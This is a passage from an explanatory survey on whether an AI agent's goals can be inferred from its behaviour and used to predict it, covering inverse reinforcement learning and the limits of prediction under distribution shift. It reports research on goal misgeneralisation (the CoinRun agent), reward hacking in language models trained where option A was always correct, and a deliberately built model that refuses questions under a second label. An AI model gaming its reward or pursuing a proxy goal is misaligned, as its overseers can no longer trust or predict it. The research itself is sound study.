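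Even a small change in the environment can make two diners with the same record choose differently. If the share of stew rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the dish is still worth 0.98 to Ben and he keeps ordering it, but a diner who values fish at 12 and stew at −10 now expects only 0.78 from it and switches. If the observer knows that nobody values a meal below 0 or above 2, then no diner who fits the record will switch until stew makes up more than 60 per cent of the dishes. The theorem assumes no such limits on rewards, so it describes the worst case.

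### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Ben's reward function differs from Ann's by what Skalse and colleagues call redistribution over next states. It moves reward between the places an action might lead to, while keeping the average the same:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every state s and action a,

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over next states in that environment.

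Rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change the best action. A driver who gets 10 for reaching the airport has the same best route as one who gets 1. Doubling every reward makes a Boltzmann-rational agent choose the best action more often, but so does doubling α, so an observer who doesn't know α cannot tell whether the agent wants something strongly or chooses carefully.

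Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the rewards to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a driver can reach the airport in two steps, by a bridge or by a tunnel. γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for the step into the airport. Now let the potential be 10 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else. Driving onto the bridge then pays 9, and leaving it for the airport pays 1 − 10 = −9. Anyone reading these numbers might think that the driver loved bridges. But the −9 comes a step later, so it counts as −8.1, and the bridge route is worth 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. The tunnel route is also worth 0.9, so the driver is as indifferent between them as before. On every route, the bonus for entering a state cancels the charge for leaving it.

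Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, even if the map changes. But this guarantee depends on the discount factor. If γ falls to 0.5 and the shaped rewards stay the same, the bridge route is worth 4.5 and the tunnel route 0.5, so the driver now strongly prefers the bridge.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which reward functions produce the same behaviour under each standard model of an agent. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows α, two reward functions produce the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution or both. The same holds for the related maximum causal entropy model, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

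A perfect agent's behaviour leaves much more about its goal open. If a perfect diner never orders the sandwich, the observer learns that the sandwich is worth less than the dish of the day, but not whether it is worth 0.8 or −1,000. An agent that makes random mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational diner, for example, makes worse mistakes less often, so the observer can infer the sandwich's value from how often the diner orders it.

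Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless for a given use, such as working out which policies the agent's goal favours, if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer.

| What behaviour leaves open | Same environment | Actions have new consequences | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the rewards | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
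| Redistribution over next states | Harmless | Can mislead | Harmless |
| Value of actions that a perfect agent rejects | Harmless for finding the best policy, but not for ranking the others | Can mislead | Can mislead |

A forecaster who expects the café to stay the same doesn't need to distinguish Ann from Ben. That may not be true if the environment changes. Skalse and Abate use a distance from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two reward functions rank policies, where 1 means the rankings are opposite. They proved that a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can be at distance 1 from the true one in the new environment, however slightly the consequences of actions or the discount factor have changed.

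### Wanting to lose and failing

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its goal into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when the observer must infer this process as well as the goal. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up, and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

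Kasparov's chess games fit two explanations equally well. The natural one is that he wants to win and is very good at choosing moves. The other is that he wants to lose and is so bad at it that he always picks the move that most harms his purpose. More generally, suppose a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, and let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p, −R) always produces the same policy as (p, R).

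Armstrong and Mindermann give other pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. The agent may care about nothing and follow a fixed list of instructions. Or it may be perfectly rational and get a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes. Every reward function fits every policy if the planner is strange enough. An assistant that tries to serve such an agent could therefore go badly wrong. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

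Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function gives the policy back. The pair with the fixed list of instructions needs a program only slightly longer than the policy's, so it is close to the simplest possible. They conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable needs a longer program, since it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious each one is. They support this by pointing out that human biases are intricate, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple method.

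This part of the argument is open to doubt. A pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a complicated policy. If people's behaviour comes from planning towards goals, a program that models the planning might be shorter than any other program for the policy. The list of instructions would then be slightly longer than the true explanation. Even a small difference in length can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely.

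However, simplicity gives almost no reason to choose between the Kasparov who wants to win and the one who wants to lose. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" and reversing the sign of every reward barely changes the program's length.

This need not matter for pure prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, compares the case to two physical theories that make identical predictions, so either would do for forecasting. Both Kasparovs play the same moves and win the same games. They would differ if something changed the planner but not the goal. Curing the second Kasparov of his mistakes would produce a player who lost every game on purpose. Likewise, a forecast that a more capable version of an AI system will pursue the same goal more effectively depends on the observer having separated the goal from the skill correctly.

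### How far a modest assumption goes

People often agree when they infer each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will settle the rest. Assuming that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to dismiss the idea that Kasparov wants to lose at chess. Boltzmann rationality is a precise version of that assumption, and under it the only ambiguities left are the scale of the rewards, potential shaping and redistribution.

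But the assumption has to be true, and no simple model of human choice is exactly true. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable. Some of their results support the modest assumption. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality but the agent makes mistakes in some other pattern, the observer still infers a reward function that gives the correct best policy for that environment, as long as the agent picks the best action more often than any worse one in every situation. To rank all the other policies correctly too, the observer must be right about everything except α. An observer who assumes that the agent is perfect has no margin for error.

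People often fail the weaker condition too, because many of their mistakes are systematic. Someone who wants an early night but always misjudges the time will keep staying up for the late film. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that this person prefers late nights, just as with the agent whose map was upside down, and more data will only make the observer more certain.

The observer can also be wrong about the environment. Suppose the diner who values fish at 12 and stew at −10 is in a café where 51 per cent of the dishes are stew, but the observer thinks it is 50. The diner prefers the sandwich. The observer concludes that fish and stew must be worth 0.78 on average, and predicts that the diner would also prefer the sandwich in a café that served equal amounts of each. The dish would be worth 1 on average there, so the diner would order it. Skalse and Abate proved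 that in all three standard models, an arbitrarily small error about where actions lead, or about the agent's discount factor, can produce a large error in the inferred reward function.

They also found that small errors in the record of the agent's behaviour can have the same effect. This is less worrying than it sounds, because their main proof uses agents that are almost indifferent between their options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 behaves almost exactly like someone with the opposite preference, and it would take about four million choices to tell them apart with any confidence. Mistaking one for the other reverses the inferred preference but hardly affects either person.

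These are all worst-case results, so they show that nobody can guarantee an accurate inference from a slightly wrong model, but not how often the inference goes badly wrong. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human choice sometimes led to large errors, but better models reduced them. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to get a better model by learning people's biases from data, but ran into considerable practical difficulties.

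Modest assumptions can be enough to forecast what an agent will favour in a familiar environment, if its mistakes are mostly random. But they don't determine its reward function accurately enough to guarantee a forecast in other environments.

### Preferences that change with time

The results so far assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same factor. Much behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what behaviour reveals about such agents.

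In their example, with k = 1, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, and then receive health benefits worth 30. At either of the first two stages, it can go home instead for 0. Before the agent buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. An agent that sticks to its original plan will exercise. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee its change of mind, will buy the membership and then go home. A sophisticated agent will foresee the change and never buy the membership. An observer who knows the reward function and the discounting therefore still needs to know how the agent deals with its own changes of mind.

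Carol and Dan are both naive agents. Carol has the rewards just described. Dan gets a reward of 1 for joining, because he likes being a member, and he values exercise at −2 and its benefits at 2. At the gym, exercise is worth −2 + 2/2 = −1 to him, the same as to Carol. Before joining, his best plan is to join and go home, which is worth 1, and Carol's best plan is also worth 1. They therefore behave identically, even though Carol wants to be fit and keeps putting it off. If they are Boltzmann-rational, they also make the same mistakes equally often. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, though, Carol would exercise once she was at the gym, because it would be worth −16 + 27 = 11 to her. Dan would still go home, because exercise would be worth −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 to him.

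Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity is almost universal in tasks that always end within a limited number of steps. For any true reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential discount factor matches the agent's own discounting over the first step, which for Carol and Dan would mean γ = 0.5. Even then, the ambiguity remains in some such tasks. These results hold even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the agent discounts. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of whether Carol and Dan will exercise next week, but it matters to a coach who wants to know which of them would welcome help.

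### Watching the agent in several environments

Changing the environment separated Ann from Ben, so an observer who can choose the environments can learn much more. Suppose the diners never make mistakes and the café owner gradually raises the share of stew. Ben switches to the sandwich when it passes 60 per cent. A diner who values fish at 1.5 and stew at 0.5 switches at 70 per cent, and Ann never does. The owner can therefore work out from the switching point how a diner's value is divided between fish and stew. But each choice by a perfect agent only shows which option is better, so the owner has to try many shares. If the diners are Boltzmann-rational and the owner knows that α = 1, the owner can learn the same thing by serving only stew for long enough, because Ann will then order the dish 55 per cent of the time and Ben 31 per cent.

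According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics removes this kind of ambiguity, leaving only the scale of the rewards and a constant added to all of them undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 how combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for an agent that follows the maximum causal entropy model, if its rewards depend only on the current state and action.

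The algebra shows what two environments need in order to be informative in that setting. A wrong reward function fits the behaviour in both only if its difference from the true one has the form of potential shaping in each of them. There must be potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that

γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s) for every state s and action a,

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over next states in the two environments. If only constant potentials satisfy this, all that remains unknown is a constant added to every reward. If every action leads to the same places in both environments, any potential satisfies it, and the second environment adds nothing. Having many environments is therefore not enough if they don't differ in the right ways.

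The agent must also have the same goal in all the environments, and the observer must know where actions lead, what the agent believes about this, and how it chooses. If the observer doesn't know how the agent chooses, no number of environments is enough to settle the goal. For example, the evidence from every board would still fit the hypothesis that Kasparov wants to lose and fails.

Some ambiguity about an agent's goal can remain however we change where its actions lead, but it may not matter. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate describe an agent that is rewarded for only one action in one state. Under one possible reward function, it gets 1 if the action leaves it in that state and 0.5 if the action takes it elsewhere. Under the other, those values are swapped. In both cases the action is always rewarded and nothing else is, so the best policy is to take it as often as possible, wherever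 it leads.

An observer may also be able to ask the agent what it prefers. Skalse and colleagues showed that if a person compares short stretches of experience and makes Boltzmann-style mistakes, unlimited comparisons would determine the reward for everything that can happen in an environment. Ben could tell the café owner that he prefers fish. The owner would then have to trust that Ben's answer reflects the same tastes as his orders.

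## Does a goal inferred in one setting predict behaviour in another?

When the café stopped selling fish, Ann and Ben behaved differently because they had wanted different things. But an agent can surprise even a forecaster who knows exactly what it wants, because it may hold beliefs about the new setting that its earlier behaviour didn't reveal. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people observed a system and those in which they use it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can still predict after such a shift.

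Their main results rely on assumptions that make the observer's task much easier. The observer sees how much utility the agent gets, so it knows the agent's goal. The agent always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, which is the only thing the observer doesn't know.

### Beliefs about cause and effect

Bellot and colleagues represent a world model as a structural causal model, which consists of variables, a rule for how each variable gets its value from the others, and probabilities for unobserved background factors. An intervention replaces one of the rules and leaves the others unchanged. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings rain. Pushing the needle back up changes the reading but not the weather. An observer who had only watched the needle and the weather, without intervening, could not be sure of this,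 because a model in which the needle controls the rain would fit the same observations.

An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for everything that can follow each of its decisions there. This is a reasonable assumption about an agent that has practised a lot in that environment. But a grounded agent can still be wrong about what would happen after an intervention it has never experienced.

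The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, in the new environment and according to the agent's own model. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer doesn't know the agent's model, but can work out the smallest gap among all models consistent with the record. If that gap is above zero, the agent must prefer the first decision, and the observer can rule out the second.

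An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To show that an agent will never take a particular harmful action, the observer must rule out that action in every situation where the agent could take it, but doesn't need strong predictability.

### Five kinds of patient

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease. Blood pressure also matters and has two levels, 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, who differ in ways nobody records, such as fitness.

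| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0? | Recovers with treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

The AI wants as many patients as possible to recover and has to choose one treatment for everyone. Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of them and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so it chooses treatment 1. It is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. The observer knows these frequencies too.

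A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Patients of kinds 1 and 4 were already at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Both kinds recover with treatment 1, but only kind 4 recovers with treatment 0. This gives treatment 1 a lead of one fifth of all patients, or 0.2.

The other three kinds make up 0.6 of the patients, and nobody has ever seen them at level 1. The AI might believe that at this level they would all recover with treatment 0 and none of them with treatment 1. The gap in favour of treatment 1 would then be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If it believes the reverse, that gap is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 is −0.8. The smallest possible gap in favour of each treatment is negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

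Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that fit the whole record. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of the patients on the second drug and treatment 0 works for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. Two AIs with these models would share the same goal and would have made the same choices throughout training, but they would treat the new patients differently.

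### When an observer can rule a decision out

Theorem 1 gives the general condition for an intervention that fixes some variables at known values z. It is simplest when utility is either 0 or 1 and the agent has no further information about the case. The observer can then rule out decision d* in favour of decision d if and only if

P(z and success, after d) + P(z and failure, after d*) > 1,

where both probabilities come from the training record. For ruling out treatment 0, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which falls short by 0.4. For ruling out treatment 1 it is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, which falls short by 0.8. These shortfalls are the two bounds from the example. Because of the "only if", no cleverer analysis of the same record could do better without further assumptions.

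The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the agent's decisions don't affect the variable that the intervention fixes, as in the hospital. Let p be the share of training cases that already had the new value, and let a be d's lead over d* in success rate in those cases. The condition is then a > (1 − p)/p. If p is one half or less, no lead is large enough, because a can't exceed 1. A lead of just over 0.11 is enough if p is 90 per cent, and just over 0.01 if p is 99 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, the smallest gap is at most −0.98, so the record is almost uninformative. Theorem 1 is therefore of little use to a developer who wants to show that an agent will never take some action under conditions that were rare in training.

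This is partly because the bounds count every model that fits the record, however odd. It would be strange if the second drug made treatment 0 work for everyone it had never been tested on and treatment 1 for none of them. An observer with a prior over world models could give this a low probability, and might be fairly confident that the AI will stick with treatment 1. But that prediction would depend on the prior, as it did with the walker who might have been going to B or C. Bellot and colleagues accept that the lack of probabilities may be a limitation of their approach.

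Knowledge about causes can help much more than more records of the same kind. Suppose the observer knows that, in the AI's model, no hidden factor such as fitness influences both blood pressure and recovery. The results for patients who were already at level 1 then apply to everyone. Among these patients, all of those given treatment 1 recovered and half of those given treatment 0 did, so the gap is 0.5 and the observer can rule out treatment 0. This inference requires the AI to believe that there is no such hidden factor, so it isn't enough that none exists.

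### Weaker assumptions

Real systems are not perfectly grounded and may not pursue exactly the utility the observer records. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the hospital example under weaker assumptions.

| What the observer assumes | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and its goal is known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
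| The AI has a proxy goal that agrees with recovery 90 per cent of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI's goal could be anything | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI is only approximately grounded, so the probability it gives any event in the training environment may differ from the true one by as much as 0.1. The figures come from sampling many such models at random and taking the lowest gap, which doesn't quite reach the worst case. Lowering each relevant probability by the full 0.1 gives −0.6 and −0.9.

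In the third row, the AI has its own idea of what counts as a good result, but it counts at least 90 per cent of real recoveries as good. Treatment 1 led to recovery at level 1 in 0.4 of all cases, so the AI counts at least 0.36 of all cases as good under that treatment. It might count every case under treatment 0 as good, which gives a lower bound of 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. Most of the fall from −0.4 occurs because the assumption covers only real recoveries, so the AI could count every failure as good. The 10 per cent disagreement about recoveries accounts for the rest. If the AI also counted at most 10 per cent of failures as good, the bound would be −0.46.

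The observer needs this 90 per cent figure only for the training environment, because the calculation allows the proxy to take any value in unseen cases. But the record contains only the real recoveries and not the AI's private version of them, so the observer can't measure how well the two agree.

The agent may also be less than perfectly rational. If it notices a difference in expected utility only above some threshold λ, the smallest gap must be above λ, not just above zero, to rule out a decision. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, no decision can be ruled out completely. With α = 1 and a gap of 0.5 between two decisions, it would still pick the worse one 38 per cent of the time. Bellot and colleagues also note that developers might train an AI never to take actions of a harmful kind, whatever their expected utility. The paper's bounds don't cover such an agent, and a forecast about it would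 need evidence that the prohibition holds.

### More environments and unknown changes

Theorem 2 covers an agent that is grounded in several environments, in which experimenters have already fixed some of the variables that the new intervention will fix. Suppose a hospital will give everyone both the second drug and a low-salt diet. Among earlier patients, 60 per cent were at level 1 and, independently, 60 per cent ate little salt, so 36 per cent met both conditions. This is below one half, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Now suppose the AI has also trained at a clinic that gave everyone the drug, where 60 per cent of patients already met both conditions. The observer could then rule out the worse treatment if the better one led by more than 0.67 among those patients.

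Testing the agent in an extra environment can never make the bounds worse, and it helps most if that environment resembles the new one in the right respects. A developer who wants to rule out a particular action should therefore choose test environments that reproduce as much of the expected change as possible.

Theorem 3 covers changes that nobody can describe. Suppose the AI learns that something different will determine patients' blood pressure in the new hospital, but not what. Then, whatever the record contains, the observer can't rule out any decision in any situation, and the smallest gap between any two decisions is −1. This is because the new rule might move every patient to the level at which nobody has seen them, and the AI could then believe anything about how they will respond. A developer who can't say how deployment will differ from training therefore can't use the training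 record alone to prove that an agent will never do something.

An observer who knows only part of what changes can still bound some of the gaps. If the AI moves to a population of older patients, and both it and the observer know that 90 per cent of them are at level 1, a further theorem shows that the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.56 for patients at that level. The gap in favour of treatment 0 could still be −1.

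An observer who can test an agent under enough interventions can learn its world model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that shows this. If the agent's utility is known and it responds almost optimally to every local intervention, an observer can use its responses to recover an approximate causal model of whatever affects that utility. If its responses are fully optimal, the model is exact. The observer needs to see the response to every such intervention, including the one a forecaster wants to predict. A forecaster who has seen only some of the responses can derive only bounds.

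### The coin at the end of the level

Developers know the reward they used in training, but the trained agent may pursue something else that coincided with that reward during training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but gets little reward there, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

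Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

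The training record fitted both "get the coin" and "go right", just as three steps to the right fitted both B and C. A forecaster who inferred that the agent's goal was the coin would have been confident, because the agent was so good at reaching it, but wrong about nearly every level where the coin lay off the agent's path.

The agent's behaviour also fits goals other than "go right". It might have been heading for the end wall, where the coin had always been. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have expected it to stop there.

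Langosco and colleagues also tested how to tell a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. They compared the explanation that a walker in a grid was heading for some goal with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. The goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 when a walker went efficiently to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 when a walker wandered at random after being put in an unfamiliar place. Goal-directedness in this sense measures how well a goal explains behaviour, so it can be high even if the goal is the wrong one.

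More varied training greatly improved the agent's behaviour, even when only 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there. These fixes worked for an ambiguity the researchers already knew about.

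Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If two goals have the same best policies in every training environment, a training method that doesn't favour some capable agents over others may produce an agent that pursues either goal. In their example, developers train an AI to say whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The AI may learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Its answers would be the same either way unless the code contained a flaw that the engineer would miss. The proof shows that training could produce the wrong goal, but not that this is likely, since real training methods favour some goals over others.

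### Predicting which goal training will produce

If an agent's preferences are regular, a forecaster might learn them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents had one target and others had two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

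The agents' choices were fairly consistent anyway. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score for each agent, treating each choice between two objects as a match won by the chosen one. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 90 per cent of the rest. This method predicts outcomes, but it requires first watching the same agent choose between other unfamiliar objects.

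They also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method simulates how training changes the value of each colour and shape, using 57 fitted parameters for a larger set of 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with a single target predicted the preferences of agents with two targets better than the alternatives they tried, partly because agents still valued features of their first target after training on the second.

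Such regularities may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. A forecaster relying on Brown and Young's finding would have expected it to choose the line. Brown and Young used a single network design and trained each agent only once, so it is unclear how widely their rules apply.

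### Language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, but researchers have now run similar experiments with language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The models were rewarded only for correct answers, but they could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

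They then tested the models on 135 problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B answered 31 per cent correctly and chose A 94 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent and 26 per cent after training on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly still solved the problems. The same ambiguous training therefore produced different results in different models, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible.

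Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B worked out the correct number in its reasoning and then chose a wrong option in 29 per cent of its answers. The habit also spread to other subjects. On one question about whether to do something harmful or earn money honestly, this model chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. An observer who saw only the version with the harmful option as A might conclude that the model had acquired a harmful goal.

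"Choose A" probably shouldn't count as a goal, because it predicts the model's actions directly and attributing a desire for A adds nothing, as with Dennett's lectern. The models were also fairly small, and they answered questions rather than using tools to bring something about. The experiment shows that ambiguous rewards can mislead an observer about what a language model has learned, but it is weaker evidence of how an inferred goal would predict an agent's behaviour.

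A capable model's behaviour can also depend on a label unrelated to the task. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that behaves this way. Further training on questions with one label raised its accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent, but also made it refuse all of the same questions under another label. This shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it happens in ordinary training.

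### Predicting the result instead of the decision

An observer who can't rule out enough decisions may still be able to predict the class of result if every remaining decision leads to it. For example, the bridge and the tunnel both led to the airport. In the hospital, patients of kind 4 recover with either treatment, so at least 20 per cent of patients will recover whatever the AI chooses.

A more ambitious forecast, that the AI will achieve close to the best possible recovery rate, can be badly wrong even though the AI wants patients to recover and has an excellent record. Suppose the first of the two models is true, so that treatment 1 would work for 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, but the AI believes the second. It will give everyone treatment 0, expecting 80 per cent to recover, but only 20 per cent will. The AI has the right goal and chooses rationally,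 and nothing in its training record could have revealed the error. Of the four premises behind the airport forecast, only the one about an accurate world model is false.

When an agent's goal is uncertain, a forecast is safer if it concerns only a result that all the plausible goals share, although the forecaster must have thought of the agent's actual goal. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" both implied that the agent would avoid the obstacles in new levels, and it did. But the two goals led to different predictions about whether it would get the coin.

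Feedback can make results easier to predict than these bounds suggest. Bellot and colleagues consider a choice the agent makes before it learns anything from the new environment, and warn that their bounds may be unreliable in systems where feedback is important. An AI that could see how its new patients were doing would soon notice that treatment 0 was failing and switch to treatment 1. An observer who couldn't predict its first choice could still predict the treatment it would settle on, but some patients would already have received the wrong treatment.

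## Do language models pursue goals consistently enough to be predicted by them?

The agents in the mazes and video games were each trained on a single task, so it made sense to look for a single goal. A language model usually takes its goal from the prompt, so the goal can change with the next prompt. Training may also give the model preferences that influence what it does under any prompt. So far, the evidence supports forecasts based on the prompt's goal better than forecasts based on these preferences. When a task is well within a model's abilities, the model usually reaches the goal in the prompt, though not always by the steps one would predict from it. Models answer fairly consistently when researchers ask what they prefer, but it is much less clear that these preferences govern what they do.

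### Scoring a goal by its predictions

To compare systems, researchers need a general measure of goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) derives one from the intentional stance. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The observer's hypothesis is a utility function, which does the same job as a reward function, with a value of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The observer considers Boltzmann-rational mice with this utility function and every possible level of reliability, then picks the one that best predicts the real mouse. The score is

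MEG = max E[log p(d) − log(1/n)], summed over the agent's decisions,

where d is the decision the agent makes, p(d) is the probability that the hypothetical agent would make it, and n is the number of options. E is the average over what the real agent does, and the maximum is over levels of reliability.

The best-fitting hypothetical mouse also goes for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

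These scores measure how strong the evidence for a goal is. Ten moves by the first mouse typically favour "it wants the cheese" over "it moves at random" by about 7 to 1, while ten moves by the perfect mouse favour it by 1,024 to 1.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the family of hypothetical mice includes ones that reliably avoid it. A high score shows that the cheese affects the mouse's movements, but the forecaster still has to check whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. Success at an easy goal earns a lower score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policies scored lower, because an agent without the goal would also succeed more often.

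If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the class includes goals about the agent's own actions, any policy that never varies gets the maximum score. This is the same problem as Dennett's lectern, and it is why they think scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful, so the goal has to concern something the text brings about.

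Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. It is how much more likely a policy is to come from choosing a reward function at random and solving for a good policy than from choosing a policy at random. They tried a related method on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. A classifier using the model's internal activity could distinguish copies trained with feedback on one word fragment per text from copies trained with feedback on all of them. This shows that training leaves recognisable traces in a model, but not that the model pursues a goal.

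### Effort and ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low MEG score however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

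They split larger tasks into parts and tested each part separately to find out what a model can do. All the tasks involved three to five toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks with an inaccurate ruler and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
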